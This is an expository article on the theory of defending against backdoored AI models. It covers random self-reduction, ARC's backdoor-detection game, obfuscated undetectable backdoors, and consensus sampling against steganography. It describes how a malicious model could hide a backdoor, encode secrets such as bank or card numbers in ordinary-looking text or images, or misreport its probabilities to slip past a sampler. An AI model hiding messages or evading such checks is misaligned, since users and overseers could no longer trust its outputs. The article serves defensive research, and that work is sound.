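The permitted error rate looks stricter than it needs to be. Eve would have to corrupt more than 87,000 of the million filings to push a true coefficient below 1/3, and 131,000 to raise an irrelevant one to 1/4. The coefficients of two yes-or-no functions differ by at most twice the share of inputs on which the functions disagree. With this bound in place of the squared distance, the same argument would protect the list up to an error rate of τ/12, or about 4% here. Even with τ = 1 the limit would be about 8%, and the 10% error of Eve's original model would still exceed it.

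### When cleaning takes less work than learning

The IRS could easily learn the majority rule without Eve, because there are only 1,140 ways to choose three boxes out of 20 and it could test each of them on the same labelled filings. The mitigator becomes worthwhile when the rule involves more boxes.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of yes-or-no functions of degree log₂ n, meaning that every character with a nonzero coefficient involves at most log₂ n boxes. These include juntas on log₂ n boxes, which ignore all the other boxes, and decision trees that check at most log₂ n boxes before answering, even if they check different boxes for different filings.

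All these functions are 2/n-heavy. For a junta on k boxes, this is because each coefficient is an average of +1s and −1s over the 2ᵏ ways of filling in those boxes. The sum of an even number of such terms is even, so any nonzero coefficient is at least 2/2ᵏ in size, which equals 2/n when k is log n.

The known method for learning this class from random samples is the low-degree algorithm, which Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan published in 1993. It estimates the coefficient of every set of up to log n boxes, and there are about 3 × 10²³ such sets when n = 1,024. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, here polynomial in n^(log n). The mitigator's list contains at most n²/4 sets, or 262,144 for the same n, and the mitigator runs in time polynomial in n.

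The gap depends on a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn juntas on log n boxes from random samples. Goldwasser and colleagues trace the conjecture to a 1993 paper by Avrim Blum and three co-authors. If somebody refuted it, the mitigator would be just as secure but might no longer save any work on juntas.

Cryptographers rely on a related assumption called learning parity with noise. A parity function is a single character, so τ = 1. The assumption is that nobody can feasibly identify the character from random samples if some of the labels are wrong. The Goldreich–Levin procedure can identify it efficiently with queries. If the assumption is right, an accurate model can be very useful to the IRS even if it comes from Eve.

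It is less clear how Eve could obtain such a model. If the conjecture about juntas is right, she cannot have learned it efficiently from random samples either. She would need far more computing power than the IRS, or a way to choose filings and have someone label them correctly.

A polynomial-time method can also require a lot of data. For functions of degree log n, the theorem permits an error rate of at most 1/(36n²), which is about one in 38 million when n = 1,024. Even if Eve's model made no mistakes in the accuracy test, the IRS would need over 110 million labelled filings to be 95% sure that it met this limit. Under the looser limit of τ/12, which is one in 6,144, about 18,000 filings would be enough. But under either limit, estimating as many as 262,144 coefficients well enough for an error rate of 1% takes tens of millions of clean filings, so the method saves computing time but may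 not reduce the number of labels needed.

### Why an error of τ² is too much

The technique fails if Eve's model can leave out a coefficient. Suppose the true label is ½x₁ + ½x₂, so that τ is ½. Eve could supply the model ½x₂, which ignores box 1, or ½x₁, which ignores box 2. Each has an average squared error of exactly (½)², or τ².

If the permitted error were τ², the mitigator would have to return nearly the same result for both models. But the Goldreich–Levin procedure would list only box 2 for one and only box 1 for the other, so the finished model would not depend on whichever box Eve had left out. Lowering the thresholds would not help, because the missing coefficient is exactly zero in her model. The clean samples contain information about it, but finding it among 2ⁿ sets is the learning problem that the IRS wanted to avoid.

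Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that raising the limit beyond τ², if possible at all, would require new ideas. Their theorem covers limits only up to τ²/36, and they leave open the range between that and τ².

The counterexample uses models that return numbers, but classifiers have a similar problem. To erase a coefficient of size τ from a yes-or-no model, Eve has to change its answers on at least τ/2 of all inputs. For the majority rule, that is a quarter of inputs. A model that just copies box 1, or just copies box 2, is wrong on exactly 25% of filings. In either case, the mitigator would return a rule based only on the box that Eve had picked.

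## Which tasks allow this kind of defence, and which do not?

All mitigators with a security proof rely on three conditions. First, the defender knows the input distribution and can sample from it. So far, this distribution has always been uniform over a simple set, such as a finite field, a convex region or all the ways of filling in a form. Second, the ground truth has global structure, so its value at one input follows from its values at inputs far away. Third, the suspect model's error is small enough that its outputs still largely follow that structure.

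These conditions are sufficient in the cases studied, but nobody knows which of them are necessary. Alam and Saalmann (April 2026) list what structure mitigation needs as an open question. But there are proofs of what goes wrong without the first or second condition.

### When the input distribution is arbitrary

A black-box mitigator's advantage over someone who learns from scratch is that it can query the suspect model. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that queries give no real advantage in agnostic learning if the learner must work for every input distribution. In agnostic learning, the labels need not exactly follow any rule in a given class, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule in that class.

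Suppose an algorithm A learns some class of rules from random labelled filings and queries. Feldman's proof turns it into a learner that needs no queries. The new learner

1. draws a large batch S of random labelled filings;
2. runs A as if S were the entire population;
3. answers A's queries from the labels in S, and gives an arbitrary fixed label to any filing outside S;
4. returns the rule that A finds.

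The invented labels do no harm, because filings outside S have probability zero in the pretend population and an agnostic learner has to work even when labels fit no rule. A succeeds on every population, so it succeeds on this one. If S is large enough, a rule from the class that does well on S does nearly as well on real filings.

Getting an error within ε of the best rule's requires a batch of on the order of d·log(d/ε)/ε² filings, plus a term for the permitted risk of failure. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. The new learner takes about as long to run as A.

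If Eve's model happens to be perfect, a mitigator that turns it into a clean model is just a learner with queries, so someone could have produced a clean model about as fast from labelled filings alone. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that a mitigator cannot both work for every input distribution and take less work than learning.

The proof fails when the distribution is fixed in advance. A batch of filings is far from uniformly distributed over all possible filings, so an algorithm designed for uniform inputs may fail on it. The mitigator for tick boxes depends on the distribution being fixed in advance. The theorem also covers only black-box access, so a defender who can read the model's parameters might do better.

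The theorem is discouraging for the IRS but not conclusive. Real filings don't follow a uniform distribution, or any other that the IRS could write down. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all distributions, but not a method made for the distribution of American tax filings.

### When the ground truth has no structure

Suppose instead that filings are uniformly distributed, but a separate coin toss decides the label of each one. Knowing some labels then doesn't help predict the others, so a global mitigator can do no better than store the labels it has seen and guess the rest.

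On a form with 20 boxes, 100,000 queries to a perfect model cover about 10% of the 1,048,576 possible filings, so the finished model is right about 55% of the time. Someone without the model would need about 105,000 random labelled filings to do equally well, because a few would be repeats. Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the number of queries and the number of samples are each at most a quarter of the number of inputs, a learner can match the mitigator using a constant multiple of that many queries and samples combined, all in samples.

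A local mitigator can query Eve's model on Ann's filing, but the security condition prevents it from relying on the output. If Eve flips her model's label on Ann's filing alone, the loss rises by less than one in a million, so the mitigator's answer must stay practically the same. Nothing else carries information about Ann's label unless her filing is among the clean samples. The mitigator is therefore right about half the time.

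### The Alignment Research Center's game

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, California, drew the boundary for a different kind of defence. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, define a game for a given class of yes-or-no functions:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution and a clean function f from the class.
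2. Chance draws an input x* from the distribution to serve as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class that disagrees with f on x* and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender also sees the label that the function gives to the input. Since there are only two labels, telling the cases apart amounts to working out the clean label. This is input-level detection, but a defender who can do it reliably can also neutralise the backdoor by reversing the label whenever the test flags an input.

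| | Secure mitigation | The Center's game |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution and true labels? | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input? | The attacker | Chance |
| Access to the suspect model | Queries only | Full description |
| Samples with true labels | Yes, for some mitigators | No, only the suspect model's labels |
| Must the defender recover the exact label? | No, a canonical label is enough | Yes |

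The attacker must choose f before seeing x*. Without this rule, the defender could lose even very simple games. Suppose each function in the class flags exactly one input. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that flags x* and an f* that flags some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that flags one random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

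*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a study of related attacks and defences, keeps the distribution fixed and lets the attacker choose the inputs, as secure mitigation does. It notes that in the Center's game the attacker controls the distribution, which makes defence harder, but cannot choose the input, which makes defence easier. A positive result in one setting therefore doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

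If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d. The defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus an amount proportional to d·ε, and never below one half. The defence trains a new predictor on about 1/(5ε) random inputs labelled by the suspect function. At least 80% of the time, a batch this small contains no input on which f and f* disagree. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and raises an alarm if most of the predictors contradict the suspect function's label for the input being checked. With d = 20 and ε = 1/100,000, each batch has about 20,000 inputs, and the proof's bound gives a win rate of about 99.7%.

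Once ε reaches 1/d, the attacker can choose a uniform distribution over d inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If f labels these inputs at random, flipping one label gives a function that was just as likely as f, so the defender can only guess.

The general predictor takes exponential time, but if a class is efficiently learnable, the defender can use an efficient learner instead. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. This defence needs no correctly labelled samples, but it takes at least as much computation as learning, and a worthwhile mitigator must take less. Some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, but the known example is artificial. It consists of random functions that disagree with one another on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose.

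### Hiding a changed answer in plain code

Christiano and colleagues also prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers essentially anything a computer can evaluate quickly, is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This form of obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function.

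The attacker's clean function is a scrambled program for a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without its key. After x* is drawn at random, the attacker writes a second program with a "punctured" key, which gives the right value everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about the value there. The attacker then adds the wrong value for x* to this second program and scrambles it.

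An intermediate program with the punctured key and the right value for x* shows why the defender can't tell the difference. It computes the same function as the clean program, so the scrambling hides the change. The defender also can't detect when the right value is replaced with the wrong one, because the value at x* looks like a coin toss to anyone who has only the punctured key. So even with the full code and the triggered input, an efficient defender does essentially no better than guessing.

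This rules out a single efficient defence that works for all circuits, but many smaller classes of circuits may still be defendable. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are defendable. The attack also requires the attacker to write the function directly. Kaneko points out that an attacker who can only poison training data never does this.

Reading the code can also help the defender. For decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, Christiano and colleagues give a defence that takes only as long as running the tree once. It counts the tests the tree applied to the input before reaching an output, and raises an alarm if there were too many.

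Suppose each tree has at most 100 end points, and the backdoored tree may differ from the clean one on at most one input in a billion. If the trees disagree on x*, and evaluating x* takes a questions in the clean tree and b in the backdoored tree, then at least a fraction 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs get the same answers to all those questions. The trees disagree on all these inputs too, so a + b must be at least 30. A random input takes 15 or more questions in the clean tree at most 0.3% of the time, because there are at most 100 end points that deep and each receives at most one input in 32,768. When x* takes fewer than 15 questions in the clean tree, it must take more than 15 in the backdoored tree, and the defender notices.

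A similar check can fail for formulas built from "and" and "or". Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from a simple clean one on a single input. Every gate in the backdoored formula receives each combination of inputs at least one eighth of the time, so the trigger produces nothing unusual at any gate. A defender might first have to rewrite the formula in a form that exposes the rare case.

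### Hard problems with and without self-correction

Complexity theorists have studied for decades which problems allow random self-reduction, and some very hard problems do. The standard example is the permanent of an n × n table of numbers. Each way of choosing n entries, with exactly one in each row and each column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them, and computing permanents exactly is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check.

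But the permanent is a polynomial of degree n in the table's entries, so Richard Lipton's method of random lines applies to it over a large enough finite field. For a 20 × 20 table, each line takes 21 queries, and the method works as long as the program is wrong on at most 1/63 of all tables, about 1.6%. A mostly correct program for the permanent would therefore be very useful even if it came from Eve.

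NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, probably do not allow this kind of defence. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that a random self-reduction for such a problem, with all queries chosen in advance, would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy is a series of increasingly general classes of problems with NP at its first level, and theorists widely believe that it has infinitely many distinct levels. *A Note on the Hardness of Problems from Cryptographic Group Actions* (2022) restates the result for NP-hard problems in general, with the hierarchy collapsing to its third level. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) uses a proof it credits to Nisan to reach the same conclusion for satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true.

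Such a reduction would give unsatisfiable formulas short proofs too. A checker runs the reduction on a formula 10,000 times and asks an untrusted prover whether each resulting query is satisfiable. The prover must support each "satisfiable" answer with variable values that satisfy the query, so it can lie only by calling a satisfiable query unsatisfiable. If the checker knows that 30% of random queries are satisfiable, it expects about 3,000 "satisfiable" answers. A prover that hid many satisfiable queries would fall noticeably short of that number, so it must answer honestly in most runs, and the majority verdict from the runs is right. If every unsatisfiable formula had a proof of this kind, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

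Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan strengthened the result in 2006. According to *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013), the same collapse follows even if the queries concern a different problem in NP. The theorem still covers only queries chosen in advance, so it does not rule out reductions in which later queries depend on earlier answers.

These results don't rule out secure mitigation for NP-complete problems, because they concern recovering the exact answer to every question. Suppose 99.9% of the formulas in some population are unsatisfiable. A mitigator that always answers "unsatisfiable" is then accurate on average, and Eve can't influence it, so it meets the accuracy and security conditions. It is still useless to anyone who cares about the other 0.1%.

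*Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (Asadi et al., 2022) extends self-correction to programs that are right on only a small share of inputs, too few for a majority vote to work. It covers both matrix multiplication and linear problems in general. For matrices, it helps that anyone can check a proposed product C = AB quickly by multiplying both sides by a random column vector. The paper also shows that if the program's average-case guarantee is weaker still, no reduction covers all linear problems, although one exists for evaluating polynomials in several variables.

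The lack of a known reduction for a task is weak evidence that none exists. Earlier methods relied on inputs with the algebraic structure of a finite field, and the first study of linear functions on tick-box inputs (zeros and ones) reported mainly negative results. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* later gave a method that tolerates errors on close to a quarter of inputs, which is the most that any method could correct uniquely.

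### Searching for the equations by computer

For four decades, experts had to find random self-reductions by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* automates the search with a program called Bitween, which evaluates a function at related random points, such as x, r and x + r, and uses regression to look for an equation relating the values. With linear regression, Bitween found reductions for 43 of 80 scientific and machine-learning functions. Letting a language model suggest other kinds of query point raised the total to 64.

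One of the discoveries concerns the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is common in neural networks:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

With x = 0 and r = 1, both values on the right are about 0.731, and the formula gives the correct result, 0.5. But it can greatly magnify errors. With r = 10, overestimating σ(r) by 0.00001 changes the result from 0.5 to about 0.44. An exact equation is therefore not enough to make a mitigator safe. On a bounded range of real numbers, the defender also has to choose r so that the queries have the right distribution.

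Unlike the 80 functions, fraud has no known formula. To find an equation for fraud, the IRS would need correct labels for filings that are related in particular ways, and random samples almost never contain such filings. The IRS could get the labels by querying Eve's model, but the equation it found might then depend on her choices. It is also unclear how much data such a search needs in general, because nobody has found a counterpart to the VC dimension for learning reductions.

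### Photographs and sentences

Recognising photographs and understanding sentences do not meet the first two conditions in any precise sense yet known. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs. A straight line through two photographs passes mostly through blends that no camera would produce, and testing a model on real photographs reveals little about its answers on those blends.

Symmetries, such as the fact that a mirrored cat is still a cat, would help this defence only if they could turn one input into almost any other, because each query has to look like a random input. Mirroring a photograph of Ann leaves it recognisably of Ann. Flips and quarter turns give only eight versions of a square picture, and Eve can corrupt all eight without any measurable loss of accuracy. Paraphrases and translations of a sentence have the same weakness.

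A random self-reduction for language would have to replace a question with several others, each of which looks on its own like a question from a random user, and then work out the answer to the original question from the replies. Alam and Saalmann say it is an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible "in any meaningful way." Some questions people ask language models clearly are, such as what the product of two numbers is modulo a third. It is hard to imagine an equivalent for deciding whether a letter is a threat, because the meaning of one letter does not seem to follow from the meanings of unrelated letters.

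This is only an intuition, but the negative results do not settle the question. Feldman's theorem concerns methods that must work for every distribution, and the labels people give to sentences are far from random. However, structure in the labels would not be enough, because if it also made the task easy to learn from random examples, the user would not need Eve's model. The most promising tasks are those that seem hard to learn from random examples but are easy to learn with queries, such as parity functions with noisy labels. Nobody has identified such a task in vision or language.

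A mitigator for photographs would also need a good canonical model, since ordinary image classifiers are easy to fool with small changes. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes secure mitigation as a way to protect a well-behaved classifier from a tiny malicious change, and studies how to train such a classifier efficiently. Its algorithm works in the agnostic setting, where no function in the class has to fit the data perfectly.

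Goldwasser and colleagues suggest two ways forward: finding broader families of tasks that are common in real data, and using the model's architecture or parameters instead of treating it as a black box. Feldman's theorem and the coin-toss argument for whole models do not rule out the second approach, but the obfuscation result shows that no efficient method of that kind can recover exact labels for every circuit.

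## Can it be done for models that generate text or images?

Every mitigator so far corrects towards a single label or number, usually by a majority vote or a median. Suppose the IRS also buys a model from Eve to write letters explaining audits to taxpayers. Thousands of different letters to Ann would be equally acceptable. Two honest models will almost never write the same one, so no letter would win a majority vote, and there is no way to take the median of a set of letters.

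A letter also allows kinds of harm that a yes-or-no answer doesn't. Eve's model could word the letter so that an accomplice can decode someone's bank details from it, while everyone else sees ordinary prose.

### Can neutralising succeed where detecting cannot?

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare the two aims formally. They describe a task by a function h(x, y), which is 0 if y is an acceptable answer to the input x and 1 if it is not. In classification, each input has exactly one acceptable answer, while in generation it may have many. A defence is an exchange in three steps:

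1. The defender trains a model f and shows it to the attacker.
2. The attacker sends back a batch of inputs.
3. The defender responds.

In defence by detection, the defender only decides whether to raise an alarm. In defence by mitigation, it also returns answers, which may differ from those of the model f. Both must meet three conditions, except with a small probability δ. First, f must have an error of at most ε on ordinary inputs. Second, the defender must not raise the alarm on an ordinary batch. Third, for every efficient attacker, either the defender must raise the alarm on the attacker's batch or the answers to that batch must have an error of at most ε. These answers are f's under detection and the defender's under mitigation. A defence by mitigation can therefore fall back on an alarm, which the mitigators described earlier cannot do.

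For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. The defender can turn a detector into a mitigator by returning the answers of the model f together with the alarm. To build a detector from a mitigator, the defender runs both f and the mitigator and raises the alarm if they disagree too often.

With ε = 1%, the proof sets the limit on disagreement between f and the mitigator at 4% of the batch. On an ordinary batch, each is very probably wrong on at most 2% of inputs, so they disagree on at most 4%. If an attacker's batch makes f wrong on more than 7% of inputs but the two still disagree on at most 4%, the mitigator must be wrong on more than 3%, which its guarantee makes unlikely. Florian Tramèr found a related equivalence in 2022 for small changes to inputs, but his conversion was computationally inefficient, whereas this one adds little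 computation.

Gluch and Goldwasser assume that the trainer is honest, and they warn that the equivalence is unclear if the trainer plants backdoors. But the disagreement test is still useful for the secure mitigators described earlier. Under the most favourable error limits for yes-or-no labels (about 0.7% for Eve's model and 2.8% for the mitigated one), the two models disagree on at most about 3.5% of ordinary filings. If a trigger makes Eve's model wrong on a filing that the mitigated model labels correctly, the IRS can flag the filing because the two disagree. A mitigator for classification therefore also provides an input-level detector, although the detector can't tell a backdoor from an ordinary mistake and might flag 3.5 million of 100 million filings.

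This is consistent with the theorem on undetectable backdoors. The theorem shows that the IRS can't find a triggered filing on its own, but the disagreement test only has to check a filing that one of Eve's customers has already submitted.

### A task that allows mitigation but not detection

The disagreement test does not work for letters, because two honestly trained models would disagree about nearly every one. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for some generative tasks no detector works, even though a mitigator exists.

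The task uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each training example reveals one new signature of the same fixed message. A question at level k contains a short proof that its writer had k different signatures, without revealing them all. An acceptable answer is a similar proof for at least k + √k signatures, with the square root rounded down. A model trained on K examples has seen only K signatures, so it cannot answer questions far above level K. It is still accurate on average, because a random question has level k with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

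The attacker starts with a question at level 1 and feeds each answer back to the model as the next question. If K is 10,000, the level exceeds what the model can handle after at most roughly 200 rounds. The attacker then submits the hard question in encrypted form. Half of all ordinary questions are also encrypted, using a scheme that lets the model compute an encrypted answer without decrypting the question. No efficient detector can tell the attacker's question from the others, even if the detector can use any polynomial number of examples and the attacker can use only a handful.

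The mitigator draws a number of fresh examples proportional to √K, which is a few hundred here. It combines their signatures with those the defender kept private after training, and can then answer questions slightly above the highest level the attacker can reach. It treats every question the same way and never raises an alarm.

The proof assumes that strongly unforgeable signatures, short publicly checkable proofs that reveal nothing else (zk-SNARKs), and identity-based fully homomorphic encryption exist. Under those assumptions, a defender can neutralise some attacks that nobody can efficiently detect. But the task is artificial, and the attack exploits the limits of an honest model. The mitigator succeeds because the defender keeps a slightly stronger model secret from the attacker, so this doesn't help an office whose only model came from Eve.

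### Judging an answer by how likely other models were to give it

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method for generative models that requires several models. Enough of them must be safe, but the user doesn't need to know which ones. The method does not rely on structure in the ground truth.

Their motivation is harm that nobody can find by examining an output, such as messages hidden in ordinary-looking text or images (steganography) or a security hole planted in computer code. Cryptographic results show that inspection can fail in both cases, however intelligent the inspector is.

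The models' probabilities contain information that the output does not. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole letter. If Eve's model encoded a bank account number in its word choices, it will have given that letter a much higher probability than an honest model would. If an honest model was about as likely to write the letter, accepting it from Eve's model is hardly riskier for the user than accepting it from the honest one.

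This means giving up answers that only one model could have produced, even brilliant ones. Kalai and colleagues defend this with the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards institute NIST approved. They say it seemed the most elegant design available, until it emerged years later that the National Security Agency had planted a backdoor in it.

### From a mixture to a median

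Suppose the IRS buys letter-writing models from three suppliers, one of whom is Eve. The simplest way to combine them is to pick one at random for each letter. But if Eve's model always writes a harmful letter, about a third of all letters will be harmful even if the other two models are safe.

A median is harder to manipulate than an average. Letters have no median, but the user could take the median of the probabilities that the models give to each possible letter, then rescale these medians so that they add up to 1. If most of the models are safe, Eve cannot push any of the medians outside the range of probabilities that the safe models give to that letter.

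The guarantee depends on the overlap of the safe models. If S is the set of safe models and pᵢ(y) is the probability that model i gives to output y, the overlap is

Δ(S) = the sum over all outputs y of the smallest pᵢ(y) among the models in S.

The overlap is 1 if the safe models are identical and 0 if they have no outputs in common. For every set of harmful outputs, the probability of harm under the median distribution is at most the sum of the safe models' probabilities of harm, divided by Δ(S). However, nobody knows how to sample efficiently from this distribution.

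### The sampler step by step

Consensus sampling uses a similar idea in a form that is easy to run. The user has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, and chooses a maximum number of rounds R. In each round, the sampler

1. picks one of the k models at random and draws an output y from it;
2. computes the probability that each of the k models gives to y;
3. divides the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and returns y with a probability equal to this ratio;
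4. otherwise discards y and starts another round.

If the sampler hasn't returned anything after R rounds, it abstains.

Take three models and three possible letters. Letters A and B are acceptable, and letter H is harmful. Models 1 and 2 are safe, though each writes H 1% of the time by accident, and model 3 is Eve's and always writes H. With s = 2, the calculation is:

| Letter | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
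|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 60% |
| B | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.327 | 60% |
| H | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.340 | 3% |

The sampler draws H in 34% of rounds but almost always rejects it. It returns A in 20% of rounds, B in 19.5% and H in 1%, so a round ends without a letter 59.5% of the time. With five rounds, the sampler abstains 7.5% of the time and returns H 2.3% of the time. With unlimited rounds, it would never abstain and would return H 2.5% of the time. The probability of H would be 1.25% under the median distribution and 34% if a model were picked at random.

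### Risk against abstention

In any round, the chance of returning a particular output is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models give it. This can't exceed the average probability that the s safe models give it, whichever models those are. Adding up over all harmful outputs and at most R rounds gives the main theorem, that the probability of returning a harmful output is at most R times the average probability that the s safest models produce one. In the example, the limit for five rounds is 5%, and the actual probability is 2.3%.

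The theorem holds for every prompt and every set of harmful outputs, so nobody has to define harm in advance. The models that count as safe can also change from prompt to prompt. The guarantee for s = 2 would therefore hold even if all three suppliers had planted backdoors, as long as no prompt triggered more than one of them.

The chance of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the probability that a single round returns an output (40.5% in the example). If most of the models are safe, more overlap between the safe ones guarantees a larger Z. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9ᴿ. Bringing that bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the limit on harm to 44 times the safe models' average.

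Whether a factor of 44 matters depends on the harm. An honest model will encode a particular 67-bit secret by chance about once in 10²⁰ letters, and 44 times that rate is still negligible. But if honest models give bad legal advice in 1% of letters, the same factor raises the bound to 44%, which is too weak to be useful. Consensus sampling therefore suits harms that a safe model would almost never cause, such as leaking a secret by encoding it in a letter.

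Kalai and colleagues prove that any rule that abstains less often has a higher worst-case risk relative to the safe models. They also bound the information that Eve can leak. One could get the same results by drawing R outputs from the safe models alone and letting Eve's model affect only which of these the user gets, if any. That is a choice among R + 1 possibilities, so an answer carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits from her. With R = 4 this is about 2.3 bits, but the leaks can add up, so 29 letters could in principle carry all 67 bits.

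This is weaker than secure mitigation, where Eve's choices make almost no difference to the output. In the example, Eve could have her model always write A or always write B instead of H. A would then make up 71% of the letters the sampler returns in the first case and 29% in the second. She can't make harmful letters common, but she can strongly influence which acceptable letter Ann receives.

### The image experiment

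Kalai and colleagues tested the sampler on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available model that generates images as sequences of tokens. They used 30 prompts, such as a lighthouse in a storm, and invented a 20-digit credit card number for each. Two of the three sources generated ordinary images. The third hid the card number in images that looked just as ordinary, and a decoder recovered the full number from all 150.

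Picking a source at random would give an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one in 30 attempts at any setting, although with so few attempts the true rate could be as high as 12%. The table compares how often it abstained with the rate the theory predicts for this set-up.

| Rounds | Abstained | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
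| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6.25% |

The prediction is simple because both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The third source gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image 0, which made it about as easy to exclude as possible. Under these conditions, each round succeeds half the time. A true abstention rate of 6.25% would produce no abstentions in 30 attempts about one time in seven, so the result at four rounds is probably luck. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a sanity check. It shows that the procedure runs on real image models, but it does not test whether independently trained models overlap enough.

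They also ran a simulation in which the two safe sources differed slightly. One produced 64 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the other produced a 1 with probability 0.52. The third source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits. The sampler suppressed long messages more strongly than short ones, because a safe source produces a one-bit message by chance half the time and a 16-bit message about once in 65,000 attempts.

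### How realistic are the assumptions?

The sampler needs each model's true output probabilities. Suppose Eve runs her model on her own servers, always sends H, and claims its probability was 0.01. The three reported probabilities are then equal, so the sampler accepts H every time it draws it, and 34% of first rounds return a harmful letter. The IRS therefore has to run its own copies of the models and draw the random numbers used for sampling. Even then, nobody can compute the exact probability of a letter from a model that reasons at length before answering, because it is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to that letter.

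The biggest obstacle is that overlap shrinks as outputs get longer. The two safe sources in the simulation overlap by about 87% over 64 bits, but over 10,000 bits the same small bias would reduce the overlap to about 5%. Two language models that differ slightly at every word may have almost no overlap when writing a full letter. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and cite experiments by Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak, who found little overlap even between models trained by the same method. The three had used a similar technique in 2023 to stop models from reproducing copyrighted work. A good model may lose less overlap than you would expect from the simple calculation, because it tends to continue in whatever style a text has begun.

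Short, tightly specified answers are more promising. Two models overlap on a yes-or-no question whenever they agree, and chemical formulas or factual identifications may also allow substantial overlap. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest creating overlap with a small model that is too weak to hide messages. Large models would give it short hints or check its finished answers, so that outputs stay close to one standard distribution. Kalai and colleagues call this the search for a canonical distribution. Such a distribution resembles the canonical models that Goldwasser and colleagues require, but it has to be built.

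The user can also multiply the chance of acceptance by 2ᴸ, capped at 1. This makes abstention much rarer, but it raises the limit on risk by the same factor and allows L more bits to leak. This may be acceptable because an attacker who doesn't know the other models may be unable to exploit the higher limits.

Finally, the method can fail if too many models share the same backdoor. With k models and s assumed safe, an attacker has to plant a backdoor with the same trigger in more than k − s of them, which means two of the three in the example. As with voting among classifiers trained on disjoint data, the protection depends on keeping the attacker in a minority. Buying from three suppliers doesn't guarantee this, because all three may have started from the same public model or trained on the same poisoned web pages. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to help more against backdoors than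 against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, because some jailbreaks work on many models.

### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical, and that malicious models can make this worse by giving safe answers very low probabilities. It proposes a successor, reliable consensus sampling, which always returns an answer.

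The first R rounds are the same, except that the sampler stores each rejected output and its chance of acceptance. If every round fails, the sampler begins a "trace phase" by keeping the s rejected outputs with the highest chances of acceptance, or all of them if there are fewer than s. For each output kept, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave that output. It then returns the output with the largest sum. Ignoring the smallest probabilities is meant to stop malicious models from vetoing safe answers.

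The first part of the paper's bound on risk is the old limit of R times the safe models' average. The second is (1 − Z)ᴿ·ρ, where ρ is the probability that the trace phase returns something harmful. The paper treats the second part as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But the paper also limits R to the number of models for its final guarantee, so the second part can be large when there are few models.

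In the example with three letters, k − s is 1, so the trace phase favors the output with the highest probability under any single model. This is H, which has probability 1 under Eve's model. With one round, the new sampler returns whatever it draws, as if it had picked a model at random, and 34% of letters are harmful. With three rounds, the maximum under the final guarantee for three models, about 14% are harmful, compared with 2% for the original sampler. The gap between the samplers shrinks to about two percentage points at five rounds and nearly disappears at ten, because the trace phase is rare by then. But if the safe models hardly overlap, which is when the original sampler would have abstained, the trace phase remains common even after many rounds.

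*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports that in experiments the new sampler was more robust and more useful than the original, and about as fast. That may well be true for many kinds of malicious model, but the improvement isn't guaranteed, as the example shows, because abstaining is part of what makes the original method safe.

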